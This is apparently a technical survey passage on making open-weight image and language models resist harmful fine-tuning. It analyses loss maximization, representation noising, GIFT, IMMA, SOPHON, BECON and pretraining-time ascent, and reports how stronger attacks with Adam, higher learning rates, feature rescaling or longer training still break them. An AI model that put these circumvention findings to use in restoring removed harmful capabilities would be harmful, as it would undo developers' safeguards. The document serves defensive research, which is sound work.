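A real model has many weights, and its loss curves strongly in some directions and weakly in others. If the curvature is 2 in one direction and 0.02 in another, 25 steps of ascent increase the error 10.8-fold in the first direction and by only 3% in the second. So loss maximization moves the weights mostly in the directions where fine-tuning can move them back fastest.

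An error in the shallow direction would take much longer to correct. The steep direction limits the step size, and its ideal step size is 0.5. At that size, each step reduces the shallow error by 1%, so a tenfold reduction takes 230 steps. But an error of 3.25 in the shallow direction adds only about 0.11 to the loss, compared with 10.6 for the same error in the steep direction. The starting loss is therefore a poor guide to how long an attack will take.

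### Where real networks differ

Part of this argument also holds when the loss is not quadratic. If the steps are very small and the data stay the same, gradient descent reverses gradient ascent, so an attacker who starts where the developer stopped retraces the developer's path in the same time.

Larger steps break this symmetry between ascent and descent. Descent is faster than ascent where the slope gets steeper as the loss rises, as it does for squared error, and slower where the loss levels off. The cross-entropy loss of language models lies between these cases because its slope approaches a constant. In a one-parameter model with two possible answers, returning from a cross-entropy loss of 10.6 to 0.09 with a step size of 0.05 takes about 470 steps, compared with 23 for squared error, and the ascent would take about as many as the return. At a fixed step size, a high starting loss could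 therefore slow an attacker more in a language model than in a diffusion model.

The small network with two weights, $Y = wvX$, has a region where the loss is high and the slope is nearly zero. If both weights are 0.01, the output is almost zero and the loss is almost 1, but changing either weight alone has hardly any effect. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 takes 59 steps to bring both weights to 0.95. In the one-number example, the same improvement in the loss takes 23 steps. An attacker who uses a step size five times as large can train the two-weight network in 13 steps instead of 59.

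Adam, an adaptive optimizer, takes steps of roughly constant length, so an attacker who uses it gains little from the steep slope where the loss is high. If every step changed the error by 0.1, the developer would need 30 steps to raise it from 0.30 to 3.25, and the attacker would need 30 to bring it back. The number of steps then grows with how far the error must move rather than with the logarithm of the loss. The attacker can still choose a higher learning rate than the developer used.

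Attackers also rarely retrace the developer's path exactly. They train on different images, and LoRA restricts their weight updates to certain directions. If the developer alternated ascent with training on safe data, the safe data also moved the weights, so reversing the malicious gradient alone does not retrace the path.

Ascent can also destroy features the model needs for every picture if it goes too far. The attacker then has to restore the model's general drawing ability as well as the malicious content, which may take many more steps. This slows the attack but also reduces stability.

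### What determines the attacker's cost

For a small step of size $a$, the loss falls by about

$$a\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\rVert^2$$

so the size of the gradient sets how much the attacker gains from each step. Curvature limits how large $a$ can be, because too long a step overshoots in the steepest direction. The steps together also have to cover the distance from the released weights to weights that produce the content.

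How far fine-tuning must move the weights depends on which features the model still has. An attacker can use any weights that work and does not have to restore the original ones. If the model can still draw brushwork, skies and faces, many working settings are nearby, and a few changes in how the prompt activates those features may be enough. The nearest working setting is farther away if the model has lost those features, even when the starting loss is the same.

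### A formula with the sign the other way

Rosati and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect loss maximization to slow an attacker. They model fine-tuning as a random journey through the space of weights and estimate the probability of getting from the released weights $\theta_0$ to weights $\theta_{t^*}$ that minimize the harmful loss. Their formula, which simplifies one by Achille and co-workers, is

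$$p \approx e^{-[\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t^*})-\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)]}\int_{\theta_0}^{\theta_{t^*}} e^{-\int_0^{t^*}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\,dt}\,d\theta(t)$$

The first factor, the static potential, depends only on the losses at the two ends. The second, reachability, adds up the possible training paths between them and depends on the gradients along those paths. The paper's text claims that gradient ascent decreases both the static distance and reachability.

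For the first factor, the printed formula implies the opposite. Its exponent is the starting loss minus the final loss, so a higher starting loss makes the factor larger. Raising the starting loss from 0.09 to 10.6, as in the one-number example, multiplies the factor by about 35,000. An appendix defines the static potential as the difference in loss between two settings of the weights but does not say which setting is the start, so it does not resolve the contradiction. The printed sign also makes physical sense, since noisy gradient descent moves downhill more readily than uphill.

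The second factor may shrink, but how much depends on how its exponent is interpreted. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, so it cannot be the exponent by itself, but the text refers to the magnitude of the gradients. If the integral uses the gradient's length, its value along the path of descent is the distance travelled, which grows from 0.30 to 3.25 in the example. That path's contribution to the second factor then falls about 19-fold, far too little to offset the first factor.

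Formulas for noisy motion normally use the squared length. The integral along the path of descent then equals the drop in loss, and the two factors cancel exactly, so a higher starting loss does not change the probability of this path.

Rosati and colleagues also use the formula to argue that the best starting weights are those whose activations carry the least information about the harmful inputs. Their experiments do not depend on the formula, but the formula does not support the idea that a high starting loss protects a model.

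### Slowing fine-tuning through curvature

A developer could instead try to change the curvature. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* starts from a standard result about gradient descent on a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. If $w_t$ is the attacker's position after $t$ steps and $w^*$ the minimum, then with a suitable step size

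$$\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert^2 \le \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2$$

The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For the steep and shallow directions above, $\kappa$ is 100, so the bound shrinks by only 1% per step. With $\kappa = 1$, the attacker reaches the minimum in one step.

The paper's theory covers an attacker who freezes the model's feature extractor and trains only a linear probe on top. If the feature extractor is a matrix $\theta$ and the rows of $X$ are the harmful inputs, a squared-error loss has a curvature matrix proportional to

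$$\theta^\top X^\top X\,\theta$$

This expression contains neither the classifier's weights nor the correct answers, so the condition number does not depend on how high the loss is. A developer can raise either the condition number or the loss without raising the other.

The paper calls a model immunized if it stays good at the original task and its features, compared with the raw inputs, make the condition number much larger for the harmful task but no larger for the original one. If the inputs of both tasks vary most and least in the same directions, no feature matrix can make one task harder and the other easier. The overlap between nude photographs and ordinary portraits could therefore be a problem here too.

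In one experiment, the original task was to predict the size of a house's lot and the "harmful" task was to predict its price. The method raised the harmful task's condition number 19-fold and lowered the original task's to about a twentieth. IMMA, which maximizes the loss after simulated fine-tuning, made both tasks harder, raising the harmful task's condition number 7.1-fold and the original task's 3.5-fold.

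The effects on deep image classifiers were smaller. On a ResNet18, with recognizing car models as the harmful task, the new method raised the condition number 2.4-fold, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. On a vision transformer, it raised the condition number 7.9-fold, and ImageNet accuracy increased slightly. IMMA reduced the ResNet18's condition number for the harmful task to 0.87 times its original value. Training a model to have a high loss after an attack therefore doesn't necessarily raise its condition number.

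An attacker who knows about the defence can get around it. Suppose the developer has shrunk one of two equally useful features to a tenth of its size, which makes $\kappa$ equal to 100. Multiplying that feature by ten restores $\kappa$ to 1. Shrinking the feature removes no information, and a linear model can be solved exactly without gradient descent. Adam also compensates for some differences in curvature by adjusting the step for each weight separately. More generally, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) proves that an adaptive attacker can efficiently undo any defence that works by changing convergence rates.

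### High loss on flat ground

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* points out a gap in the argument from curvature. The inequality above is an upper bound on the remaining distance, so a slowly shrinking bound does not prove that the attacker moves slowly. In the earlier example with two directions, the condition number is 100, but after loss maximization almost all the error lies in the steep direction, so the attacker removes it quickly.

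The paper therefore derives a lower bound on the loss that remains after an attack. The bound is a term that grows with the starting loss, minus a term for the squared gradients along the attacker's path. According to this bound, a high starting loss can slow an attack if those gradients stay small, so the developer needs a plateau where the loss is high and nearly constant.

Plain loss maximization on squared error tends to produce the opposite. For a strongly convex loss with smallest curvature $\sigma_{\min}$ and minimum $\mathcal{L}^*$, the paper shows that

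$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\rVert^2 \ge 2\sigma_{\min}\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}^*)$$

A high loss thus forces the gradient to be large unless the smallest curvature is tiny.

The paper's method for language models, BECON, trains for both properties. One term penalizes the model if a single small step on harmful data would reduce the harmful loss, which flattens the loss surface. Other terms increase an estimate of the condition number. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful data and measured the share of harmful answers. With ordinary safety training, the share was 23.9%. Adding only the condition-number terms lowered it to 20.1%, while adding only the flattening term lowered it much further, to 10.4%. Adding both lowered it to 3.7%.

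In another experiment, the researchers made a language model forget hazardous biology knowledge with negative preference optimization, then trained it on the forgotten material. Its error rate on a biology test fell from 74% to 49% after three passes through the data. A second model, made to forget with BECON's terms added, still had an error rate of 74% after the same training. The two models started with similar error rates, so starting performance did not predict how well they resisted relearning.

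BECON's advantage shrinks against stronger attacks. When the attacker trained Llama-2-7B on harmful data alone, 1% of answers were harmful after five passes through the data, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. When the learning rate was five times the one that gave 1%, 34% of answers were harmful, compared with 10% for representation noising. Under the strongest attacks, more than 50% were harmful with either method. The researchers conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

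### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a measure of how hard forgotten data are to relearn. They fine-tune the model on the forgotten data, subtract the lowest achievable error from the error at each moment, and add up the result over the whole run:

$$\text{delay} = \int_0^\infty \left[\Phi(\theta_t)-\Phi(\theta^*)\right]dt$$

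Here $\Phi$ is the error on the forgotten data, $\theta_t$ the weights after relearning for time $t$, and $\theta^*$ the weights that fit these data best. The delay is the area under the relearning curve, and a larger value is supposed to mean better unlearning. For gradient descent on a convex loss, Tran and Woo prove an upper limit of

$$\text{delay} \le \kappa\,\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)\right]$$

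Loss maximization raises the starting loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)$ and therefore this limit, but a higher limit does not guarantee a longer delay, and a longer delay does not always mean more steps. Tran and Woo's theorem uses a step size of one divided by the largest curvature. In the one-number example, that step size is 0.5, and the attacker needs only one step from any starting point. Loss maximization still increases the delay from 0.09 to 10.6, because the measure depends on how bad the model was at the start as well as how long it took to recover.

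Tran and Woo also tested their methods on Stable Diffusion, providing one of the few measurements of how gradient ascent affects relearning in a diffusion model. They removed nudity with ESD or with SalUn, which changes only the weights most important to the forgotten data, and then with versions that included gradient ascent, random noise in the weights, or both. They used Adam for relearning because they found that plain gradient descent could not train the model.

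| Method | Nudity score before relearning | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.413 | 538.0 |
| ESD with gradient ascent | 0.415 | 526.7 |
| ESD with ascent and noise | 0.330 | 517.2 |
| SalUn | 0.500 | 530.4 |
| SalUn with gradient ascent | 0.337 | 523.8 |
| SalUn with ascent and noise | 0.250 | 506.5 |

Gradient ascent made relearning slightly faster in both cases, contrary to what the theory had suggested. For SalUn, it also reduced the nudity in the model's pictures. Tran and Woo attribute the faster relearning to Adam. Another possibility is that the versions with gradient ascent were less damaged overall, and so easier to train, since they also made better pictures of ordinary objects. Adding gradient ascent made a difference of only 1% to 2%, and it was always combined with another method. The result is mainly evidence that adding it does not reliably slow an attacker.

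### Gradient ascent during pretraining

In language models, gradient ascent can make relearning much slower if developers apply it during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of four sizes from scratch on educational web pages and tried to keep them from learning medicine. They used a classifier to rank the pages by medical content and removed the highest-ranked pages, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the remaining pages, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages. The ascent steps increased the total computation by only about 2%.

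They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed, using whichever learning rate worked fastest. They counted the attack as successful once the model predicted unseen papers as well as a model of the same size trained on all the pages. The table shows how many millions of PubMed tokens (words or pieces of words) this took. For comparison, it includes RMU, an unlearning method that Glarou and Jaggi applied to the filtered model after training.

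| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with ascent | Ascent relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05× |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07× |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53× |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36× |

The advantage of ascent grew with model size, while RMU's stayed about the same. Ascent was weaker on the largest model, with a learning rate three times that of ordinary training instead of five, so a more aggressive setting doesn't explain that model's result.

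Most of the difference came from when gradient ascent was applied. When Glarou and Jaggi applied it to the finished 521-million-parameter model, with a term to preserve its other predictions, the attacker needed only 1.04 to 1.06 times as much text as after filtering alone. Interleaving ascent on the same documents with pretraining raised this to 13.53 times. Methods such as *GIFT* change an existing image model, so they resemble ascent on the finished model, which barely helped.

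### High losses that vanish in a few steps

The starting loss cannot by itself explain the difference in resistance. The 521-million-parameter model with interleaved ascent started with a loss on PubMed text 11.10 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 to 0.52 above it for ascent after training. But a variant of the training procedure produced a similarly high loss without the resistance.

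Optimizers such as Adam and Muon keep running averages of past gradients. In the main experiments, Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training steps and ascent steps. In the variant, both kinds of step shared the same averages. Each row below compares the two versions, and the last two columns again give the amount of fine-tuning relative to filtering alone.

| Model and optimizer | Extra medical loss, separate | Extra medical loss, shared | Fine-tuning, separate | Fine-tuning, shared |
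|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million, Muon | 0.47 | 10.99 | 1.66× | 1.62× |
| 113 million, AdamW | 0.75 | 13.83 | 1.93× | 1.79× |
| 224 million, AdamW | 8.11 | 25.23 | 3.35× | 2.47× |

In the first row, sharing the averages raised the extra loss from 0.47 to 10.99. An extra loss of 10.99 means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 60,000 times lower on average. Yet the attacker needed slightly less text for this version than for the one without shared averages, because almost all of the added loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps. Someone who tested only the released models would have wrongly ranked the version with shared averages as more resistant to fine-tuning.

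Sharing the averages also damaged neighbouring knowledge far more. In the same pair of models, the loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.60 with shared averages and by 0.57 with separate ones, although the two models had nearly the same loss on general text. These comparisons come from one fine-tuning run each, but the gap in starting loss is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

### Starting late and choosing the loss

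Glarou and Jaggi also varied when the ascent began, while keeping the number of ascent steps fixed and the damage to general text about equal. Starting after 60% of pretraining gave the most resistance at every size they tested. For the smallest model, the attacker then needed 3.67 times as much text as after filtering alone, compared with 3.05 times when ascent ran from the beginning. The same multiples were 6.78 and 4.07 for the 224-million-parameter model, and 16.01 and 13.53 for the 521-million-parameter model.

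A late start makes the ascent steps more frequent, but this does not explain the benefit. When the smallest model received equally frequent ascent steps from the beginning, the attacker needed only 2.77 times as much text. The late start also impaired biology more than an early start did. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model has to develop separate features for medicine and for other subjects before ascent can damage one without the other, and that larger models may reach this point earlier in training.

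Surprisingly, plain gradient ascent offered the best trade-off between resistance and damage to general text when Glarou and Jaggi compared it with six alternative losses in the smallest model. One alternative stopped lowering a token's probability once it was as low as a random guess, and others trained the model to give uniform predictions or to imitate a weaker model. Plain ascent has no limit on how far it lowers a probability, but that probably mattered less here because 50 ordinary training steps followed each ascent step and could repair much of the damage before the next one.

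This repair may also help explain the resistance. Ordinary training probably corrects the parts of each ascent step that hurt general text, leaving changes specific to medicine that accumulate over the run (about 1,250 ascent steps at the largest size). A short burst of ascent on a finished model is not filtered this way, and most of its effect may lie in directions that any fine-tuning quickly corrects. Glarou and Jaggi did not examine the models' representations, so they cannot tell whether the suppressed models contain less medical knowledge or organize it so that it is harder to use.

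### A small cost in absolute terms

Twenty times as much fine-tuning is still very little. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in its pretraining. At 40,960 tokens per step, the attack took about 51 steps, compared with two or three after filtering alone. Every model in the study reached the target within the attacker's budget.

When the 521-million-parameter model with interleaved ascent could again predict PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered model, it was still worse at medical exam questions and general questions than the model with filtering alone was when it reached the same target. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest models until it had used 0.08% as much text as pretraining, and the models with ascent still did worse on the medical questions.

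The method may be hard to apply to image models. The developer has to use it during pretraining, but Stable Diffusion and most of the other models that people fine-tune have already been pretrained. Squared error also has a steeper slope at high loss than cross-entropy does, so the method could slow an attacker less. However, the effect grew with model size in Glarou and Jaggi's tests, and Stable Diffusion's U-Net, with about 860 million parameters, is within the range they tested. They trained each language model only once and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so it is uncertain whether the trend would hold for other text, and even less certain for images.

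## What is added to loss maximization to resist re-adaptation

A developer whose image model is already finished cannot interleave ascent with pretraining as Glarou and Jaggi did. For finished models, researchers have mostly added one of two things to loss maximization. Some penalize intermediate activations, hoping to leave less malicious content in the layers before the output. Others simulate the attacker's fine-tuning during defensive training, to raise the loss after an attack as well as at release. *GIFT* uses the activation penalty and the nested structure of the second approach, but does not simulate an attack.

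### Representation noising in a language model

Rosati and colleagues train the model on three terms at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The first term of the loss is a retain term, and the last is loss maximization on harmful answers. The middle term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. It is defined as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, but computing that requires the true distribution of the activations, which is unknown. The implementation instead uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs only samples.

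MMD compares samples in pairs. A kernel such as $k(a,b)=e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2}$ gives 1 for identical vectors and nearly 0 for distant ones. With $z$ for activations and $n$ for noise,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') + \mathbb{E}\,k(n,n') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,n)$$

This is zero when the two distributions are the same. If every activation has collapsed to 0, the three averages for a single entry are 1, 0.58 and 0.71, and the result is 0.16. The loss therefore penalizes activations that merely shrink instead of being as spread out as the noise.

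Activations that look like noise can still contain information about the input. If the input $X$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the layer copies it, so that $Z = X$, the MMD is zero, yet $X$ can be recovered exactly from $Z$. Rosati and colleagues reason that if the activations followed the noise distribution *for each given input*, they would contain no information about that input. That is correct, but the MMD pools the activations of many inputs, so it cannot enforce this condition. Only experiments can show whether the term removes any information.

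The ascent term can grow until it dominates the others, so Rosati and colleagues take its logarithm, which divides the gradient by the loss. In the one-number example, as the error grows from 0.30 to 3.25, the slope would then fall from 6.7 to 0.6 instead of rising from 0.6 to 6.5. The researchers also compute the ascent loss at every layer. Because a harmful answer and a refusal share the same question, they mask the question out of both the ascent and the noising. Without this mask, the harmfulness score after the strongest attack rose from 0.12 to 0.74, and without the layer-by-layer ascent it rose to 0.65.

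### How well the noising holds

The full method did far better than loss maximization with a retain term. After the same six attacks, the noised model scored between 0.08 and 0.13, while the adversarial-loss model had scored between 0.26 and 0.77. After fine-tuning on toxic text, the noised model scored at most 0.07, while the undefended model reached 0.74.

In an ablation, Rosati and colleagues removed the noising, and the model still scored 0.08 after the weakest attack but 0.71 after the strongest. When they removed loss maximization and kept the noising, the model scored 0.77 after the weakest attack, worse than the 0.47 of an undefended model. (The labels in their table are ambiguous, but they write that noising alone made things worse.) So noising depends on loss maximization at least as much as the reverse. They guess that noising alone compresses the representations, which could make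 them easier to learn from.

To find out where in the network the defence has to act, they repeated it with some layers frozen. Llama-2-7B-chat has 32 layers, numbered from 0.

| Layers frozen during the defence | Lowest rate, 1,000 examples | Lowest rate, 10,000 examples | Middle rate, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
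| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that a defence must reach deep into the network, and the last rows support this, since there is no protection when the early layers are left unchanged. This is better evidence than their probes gave because it comes from changing which layers are trained and measuring the effect. It doesn't establish that the early layers matter because they lose information, as freezing them also prevents gradient ascent from changing them in any other way.

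One row does not fit the others, because freezing only the last layer ruined the defence against 10,000 examples, but freezing the last twelve layers, including that one, did not. Chance differences between runs could explain this, because the method is extremely sensitive and all the main results use one random seed. With two other seeds, the scores after the strongest attack were 0.75 and 0.77. Doubling the defence's learning rate gave 0.74, and a second pass through the defensive data gave 0.78.

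Stronger attacks also succeed. At the highest learning rate in the main comparison, two passes through 10,000 examples were enough to break the defense. At just under four times that rate, the score reached 0.74. BECON's developers tested representation noising independently and also broke it with their strongest attacks. The evidence is limited, since this is only one outside test and both teams used Llama-2-7B, but both found that noising makes an attack harder without stopping a persistent attacker.

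### GIFT's noise term pulls towards a constant

For Stable Diffusion, Abdalla and colleagues replace the MMD with something simpler. They draw noise with the same mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ as the activations $z^{(j)}$ of layer $j$, and minimize the mean squared error between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\text{MSE}\left(z^{(j)},\epsilon^{(j)}\right),\qquad \epsilon^{(j)}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)$$

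This looks like a minor change but has a different minimum. The noise is new at every step, so an activation cannot follow it and can only do well on average. For one activation $z$, that average is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(z-\epsilon)^2 = (z-\mu)^2+\sigma^2$$

which is smallest at $z=\mu$. The term therefore pulls every activation towards the mean of its layer. Activations that really were random, with the right mean and variance, would have an expected loss of $2\sigma^2$, twice as much as activations that all sit at the mean.

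The target also moves, because the algorithm measures $\mu$ and $\sigma$ again at each step. As the activations draw together, the noise narrows with them. If the optimizer could adjust the activations directly with a step size of 0.05, each step would replace an activation with 0.9 times itself plus 0.1 times the noise, which multiplies the variance by $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. After 25 steps, the standard deviation would be about 8% of its original value. GIFT's term rewards this collapse, which MMD penalizes.

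The collapse may not be a flaw, because a layer that gives the same output for every input contains no information about the input. At its exact minimum, GIFT's term would therefore achieve the goal of the mutual-information argument, which the MMD does not guarantee. But training stops well short of the minimum, and activations that have shrunk to 8% of their original spread keep their old pattern, which a later layer can scale up again. If the mean is computed separately for each image, it can also differ between images and carry some information. The loss covers all layers, but training on it changes only the cross-attention weights, so the convolutions and skip connections still pass the image through.

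The noise term may have a second function, which is to hold back the ascent. The complete immunization loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{immunize}} = \mathcal{L}_{\max} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$$

If the last of the $n$ layers is the U-Net's output, its activations are the noise estimate itself, and pulling them to their mean is close to the zero-prediction loss of Deng and colleagues. For a single estimate $\hat\epsilon$ with mean zero, and with both terms on the same scale, the part that depends on the estimate is

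$$-(\hat\epsilon-\epsilon)^2+\beta\,\hat\epsilon^2$$

This loss is unbounded below when $\beta < 1$, as in plain loss maximization, but has a minimum at $\hat\epsilon = -\epsilon/(\beta-1)$ when $\beta > 1$. At $\beta = 2$ the optimal prediction would be the true noise with its sign flipped, and at $\beta = 11$ it would be a tenth of that. A large $\beta$ would thus make GIFT stable and push its noise prediction close to zero.

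### Rehearsing the attack

IMMA and SOPHON try to measure what an attacker could achieve and to make that worse. Zheng and Yeh write IMMA's goal as two nested problems:

$$\max_{\theta}\; L(x_I, c;\theta,\phi^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\, L(x_A, c;\theta,\phi)$$

The inner problem simulates an attack by fine-tuning the weights $\phi$, for instance a LoRA addition, on malicious images $x_A$. The outer problem then changes the model's cross-attention weights to raise the loss on other malicious images $x_I$ after this fine-tuning.

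The two directions from the previous section have curvatures of 2 and 0.02, so for the same error, plain ascent pushes 100 times as hard in the steep direction, where fine-tuning quickly repairs the damage, as in the shallow one. If a mock attacker first takes steps of size 0.05 and the gradient is computed where the attacker ends up, this ratio is still 90 after one step but falls to about 7 after 25. After 50 steps, the ascent pushes nearly twice as hard in the shallow direction. A long mock attack therefore shifts the damage to where a real attacker repairs it slowly, while a short one gives nearly the same result as plain loss maximization.

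Running the mock attack to the end in every round would take too much compute, so Zheng and Yeh take a single gradient step each time. To make up for this, they start each mock attack where the previous one stopped. When the attack changes the model's own weights, as DreamBooth does, loss maximization also continues from the attacked weights. Without either of these measures, DreamBooth learned the forbidden object.

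IMMA cut the average rate at which LoRA fine-tuning restored erased objects from 45.5% to 2.2%, though the rate for churches, the worst case, was 11.8%. It was less effective against nudity. After fine-tuning, a detector found 80% fewer instances than in the original Stable Diffusion's output, compared with 60% fewer without IMMA. IMMA was much less effective against DreamBooth. Across ten personal objects, it lowered the DINO similarity between the generated and the real object by 12% on average, compared with 37% against Textual Inversion, and two of the objects, a chair and a lighthouse, were more similar with IMMA than without it.

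In all of these tests, the attacker used the same adaptation method that IMMA had simulated during training. Zheng and Yeh also trained the protection against DreamBooth and attacked with Textual Inversion, and vice versa. They found that the protection carried over, but they show only example images.

### A longer rehearsal

SOPHON simulates fine-tuning attacks more thoroughly. In each round, Deng and colleagues run mock attacks of 50 steps with Adam, drawing the learning rate at random from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ and the batch size from 50 to 250. They measure the model's performance on restricted data after every step and add up the results, so the model has to perform badly throughout the attack, not only at the end. They then take an ordinary training step on the original data, and repeat the cycle 800 times. To save computation, they ignore how changing the released weights would alter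 the course of the mock attack, which makes the update less accurate.

They then took their diffusion model, which was trained on small photographs and protected against learning faces, and fine-tuned it on faces for 20 epochs. Its noise-prediction error fell only from 0.990 to 0.705. The unprotected model reached 0.457 after one epoch, and a model trained from scratch reached 0.479 after 20. The protection fully succeeded by their own standard, because an attacker would have done better to train from scratch.

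The attack was mild, however. The default attacker uses gradient descent with momentum, which was much weaker than adaptive optimizers in tests on an image classifier. With momentum, accuracy on the restricted task stayed near the 10% of random guessing. It eventually reached 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta, about 10 to 13 percentage points above training from scratch. The attacker needed 40 to 50 epochs to get there, roughly ten times as many as for training from scratch. The face error was also still falling when the diffusion test ended, from 0.750 at epoch 15 to 0.705 at epoch 20. An attacker who used Adam and trained for longer might well have reduced it much further.

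### GIFT's algorithm

Abdalla and colleagues describe GIFT as a bi-level method inspired by IMMA, and the two formulas look alike. The difference is in the inner problem. IMMA's trains on malicious images, as an attacker would. GIFT's trains on safe ones. Each iteration of the algorithm does one of two things:

- In a safe step, it draws safe images, computes the ordinary noise-prediction loss, and moves all U-Net weights $\theta$ downhill.
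- In a malicious step, it draws malicious images, computes $\mathcal{L}_{\max}$, records the activations of every layer, draws matching noise, computes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$, and moves only the cross-attention weights $\psi$ down the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{immunize}}$.

GIFT raises the loss at the current weights without estimating what fine-tuning would do. By its objective, it is therefore a suppression method with a retain term and a penalty on activations, and any persistence must come from the penalty or from the alternation. One advantage of omitting the estimate is that GIFT, unlike IMMA, doesn't need a separate immunization for each attack method.

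Abdalla and colleagues credit the alternation with more than bookkeeping. Expanding a safe step followed by a malicious one gives

$$\psi''\approx\psi-\alpha_P\nabla L_P-\alpha_I\nabla L_I+\alpha_P\alpha_I\,\nabla^2L_I\,\nabla L_P$$

where $L_P$ is the loss on safe data, $L_I$ the immunization loss and the two $\alpha$ are learning rates. They argue that the last term coordinates the two goals, so that immunizing the model does less harm to safe pictures.

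The term appears because the second gradient comes from weights that the first step has already moved. Any two steps taken one after the other produce such a term, whatever the losses. In the opposite order it would be $\alpha_P\alpha_I\nabla^2L_P\nabla L_I$. Over a long run, safe steps precede malicious ones about as often as they follow them, so both versions accumulate almost equally, and

$$\nabla^2L_I\,\nabla L_P+\nabla^2L_P\,\nabla L_I=\nabla\left(\nabla L_I\cdot\nabla L_P\right)$$

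The plus sign in the update means that training drifts towards weights where the two gradients agree more, which matches the direction of the claim. The effect may be small, though, because the extra term is smaller than the malicious step by a factor of about the learning rate times the curvature. The term also shrinks with the safe gradient, which is small when the safe pictures are already good. The main experiments do not compare GIFT with adding the two losses, so they do not show whether the alternation matters.

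### GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on 26 objects, ten art styles and explicit images. For each object, they also generated 500 safe pictures from prompts for its general category. They immunized the model for about 1,000 steps, then attacked it with DreamBooth, using images held out from immunization. The paper presents most results as curves and example pictures, so exact figures are hard to give.

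For objects, GIFT was less effective than IMMA but better than no defence. After the attack, the model immunized with GIFT scored about as low on CLIP as one with IMMA when prompted for a tortoise plushie on the beach, but on average its images looked somewhat more like the forbidden object.

The Van Gogh test is more informative about resistance because it follows the attack over time. The model with IMMA produced pure noise throughout, while the model erased with ESD produced a cat in Van Gogh's style by step 100. With GIFT, the attack produced noise until about step 600, when pictures resembling the attacker's training images began to appear, but they did not show a cat. Abdalla and colleagues call this a sweet spot because the model memorizes individual pictures without regaining the style, and it keeps some ability to learn from new data, which is desirable when the data are harmless.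 The curves for the other nine artists look similar.

That reading seems fair for an attacker who wants new works in an artist's style. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to reproduce particular explicit images or a particular person's face, because memorizing a few training pictures achieves most of that goal. The delay is also short, since 600 steps take about three minutes on one A100 at the speed Ruiz and colleagues report for DreamBooth.

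GIFT worked well against explicit content. Fine-tuning on explicit images still produced noisy or failed pictures at step 2,500, the last step shown, while the same model could learn a safe subject. Abdalla and colleagues also trained an immunized model for another 1,000 steps on a harmless prompt for a barn and mountains. This improved its safe pictures and made it more resistant to the explicit ones, although harmless training usually weakens a defence. They leave the explanation to future work. In another set of example pictures, LoRA also failed to restore content that GIFT had removed.

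They acknowledge several limits. A developer needs a representative set of malicious images, which can be hard to collect. Each immunization covers one concept, and they have not tried covering several at once. They also warn that a more sophisticated attack might get around the defence. Without an ablation, it is unclear how much the noising adds to loss maximization in an image model.

### Hardening an erased model

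More recent work partly abandons loss maximization. Aladawi and colleagues adapted projected gradient unlearning (PGU) from image classifiers. PGU starts with a model from which another method has already erased a concept, then trains it a little further while restricting the directions in which the weights can move.

The restriction uses a handful of retained concepts. For a golf ball, these might be a ping-pong ball, a pearl, a marble and an egg. The developer runs their prompts through the U-Net, records the activations that enter each layer, and finds the few directions that account for most of them, typically 70%. If $P$ is the projection onto those directions, each hardening step replaces the gradient $g$ of a layer's weights with

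$$g-gP$$

and the layer then responds to anything in the protected directions exactly as before. Hardening takes 100 steps and about six minutes.

In a two-dimensional example, the retained concept enters a layer as $(1, 0)$ and the erased one as $(0.8, 0.6)$. An ordinary erasing step changes the weights along $(0.8, 0.6)$. The projection reduces this to $(0, 0.6)$, so the response to the retained concept stays the same, which satisfies stability, and the response to the erased one changes by $0.6\times0.6 = 0.36$ instead of 1.

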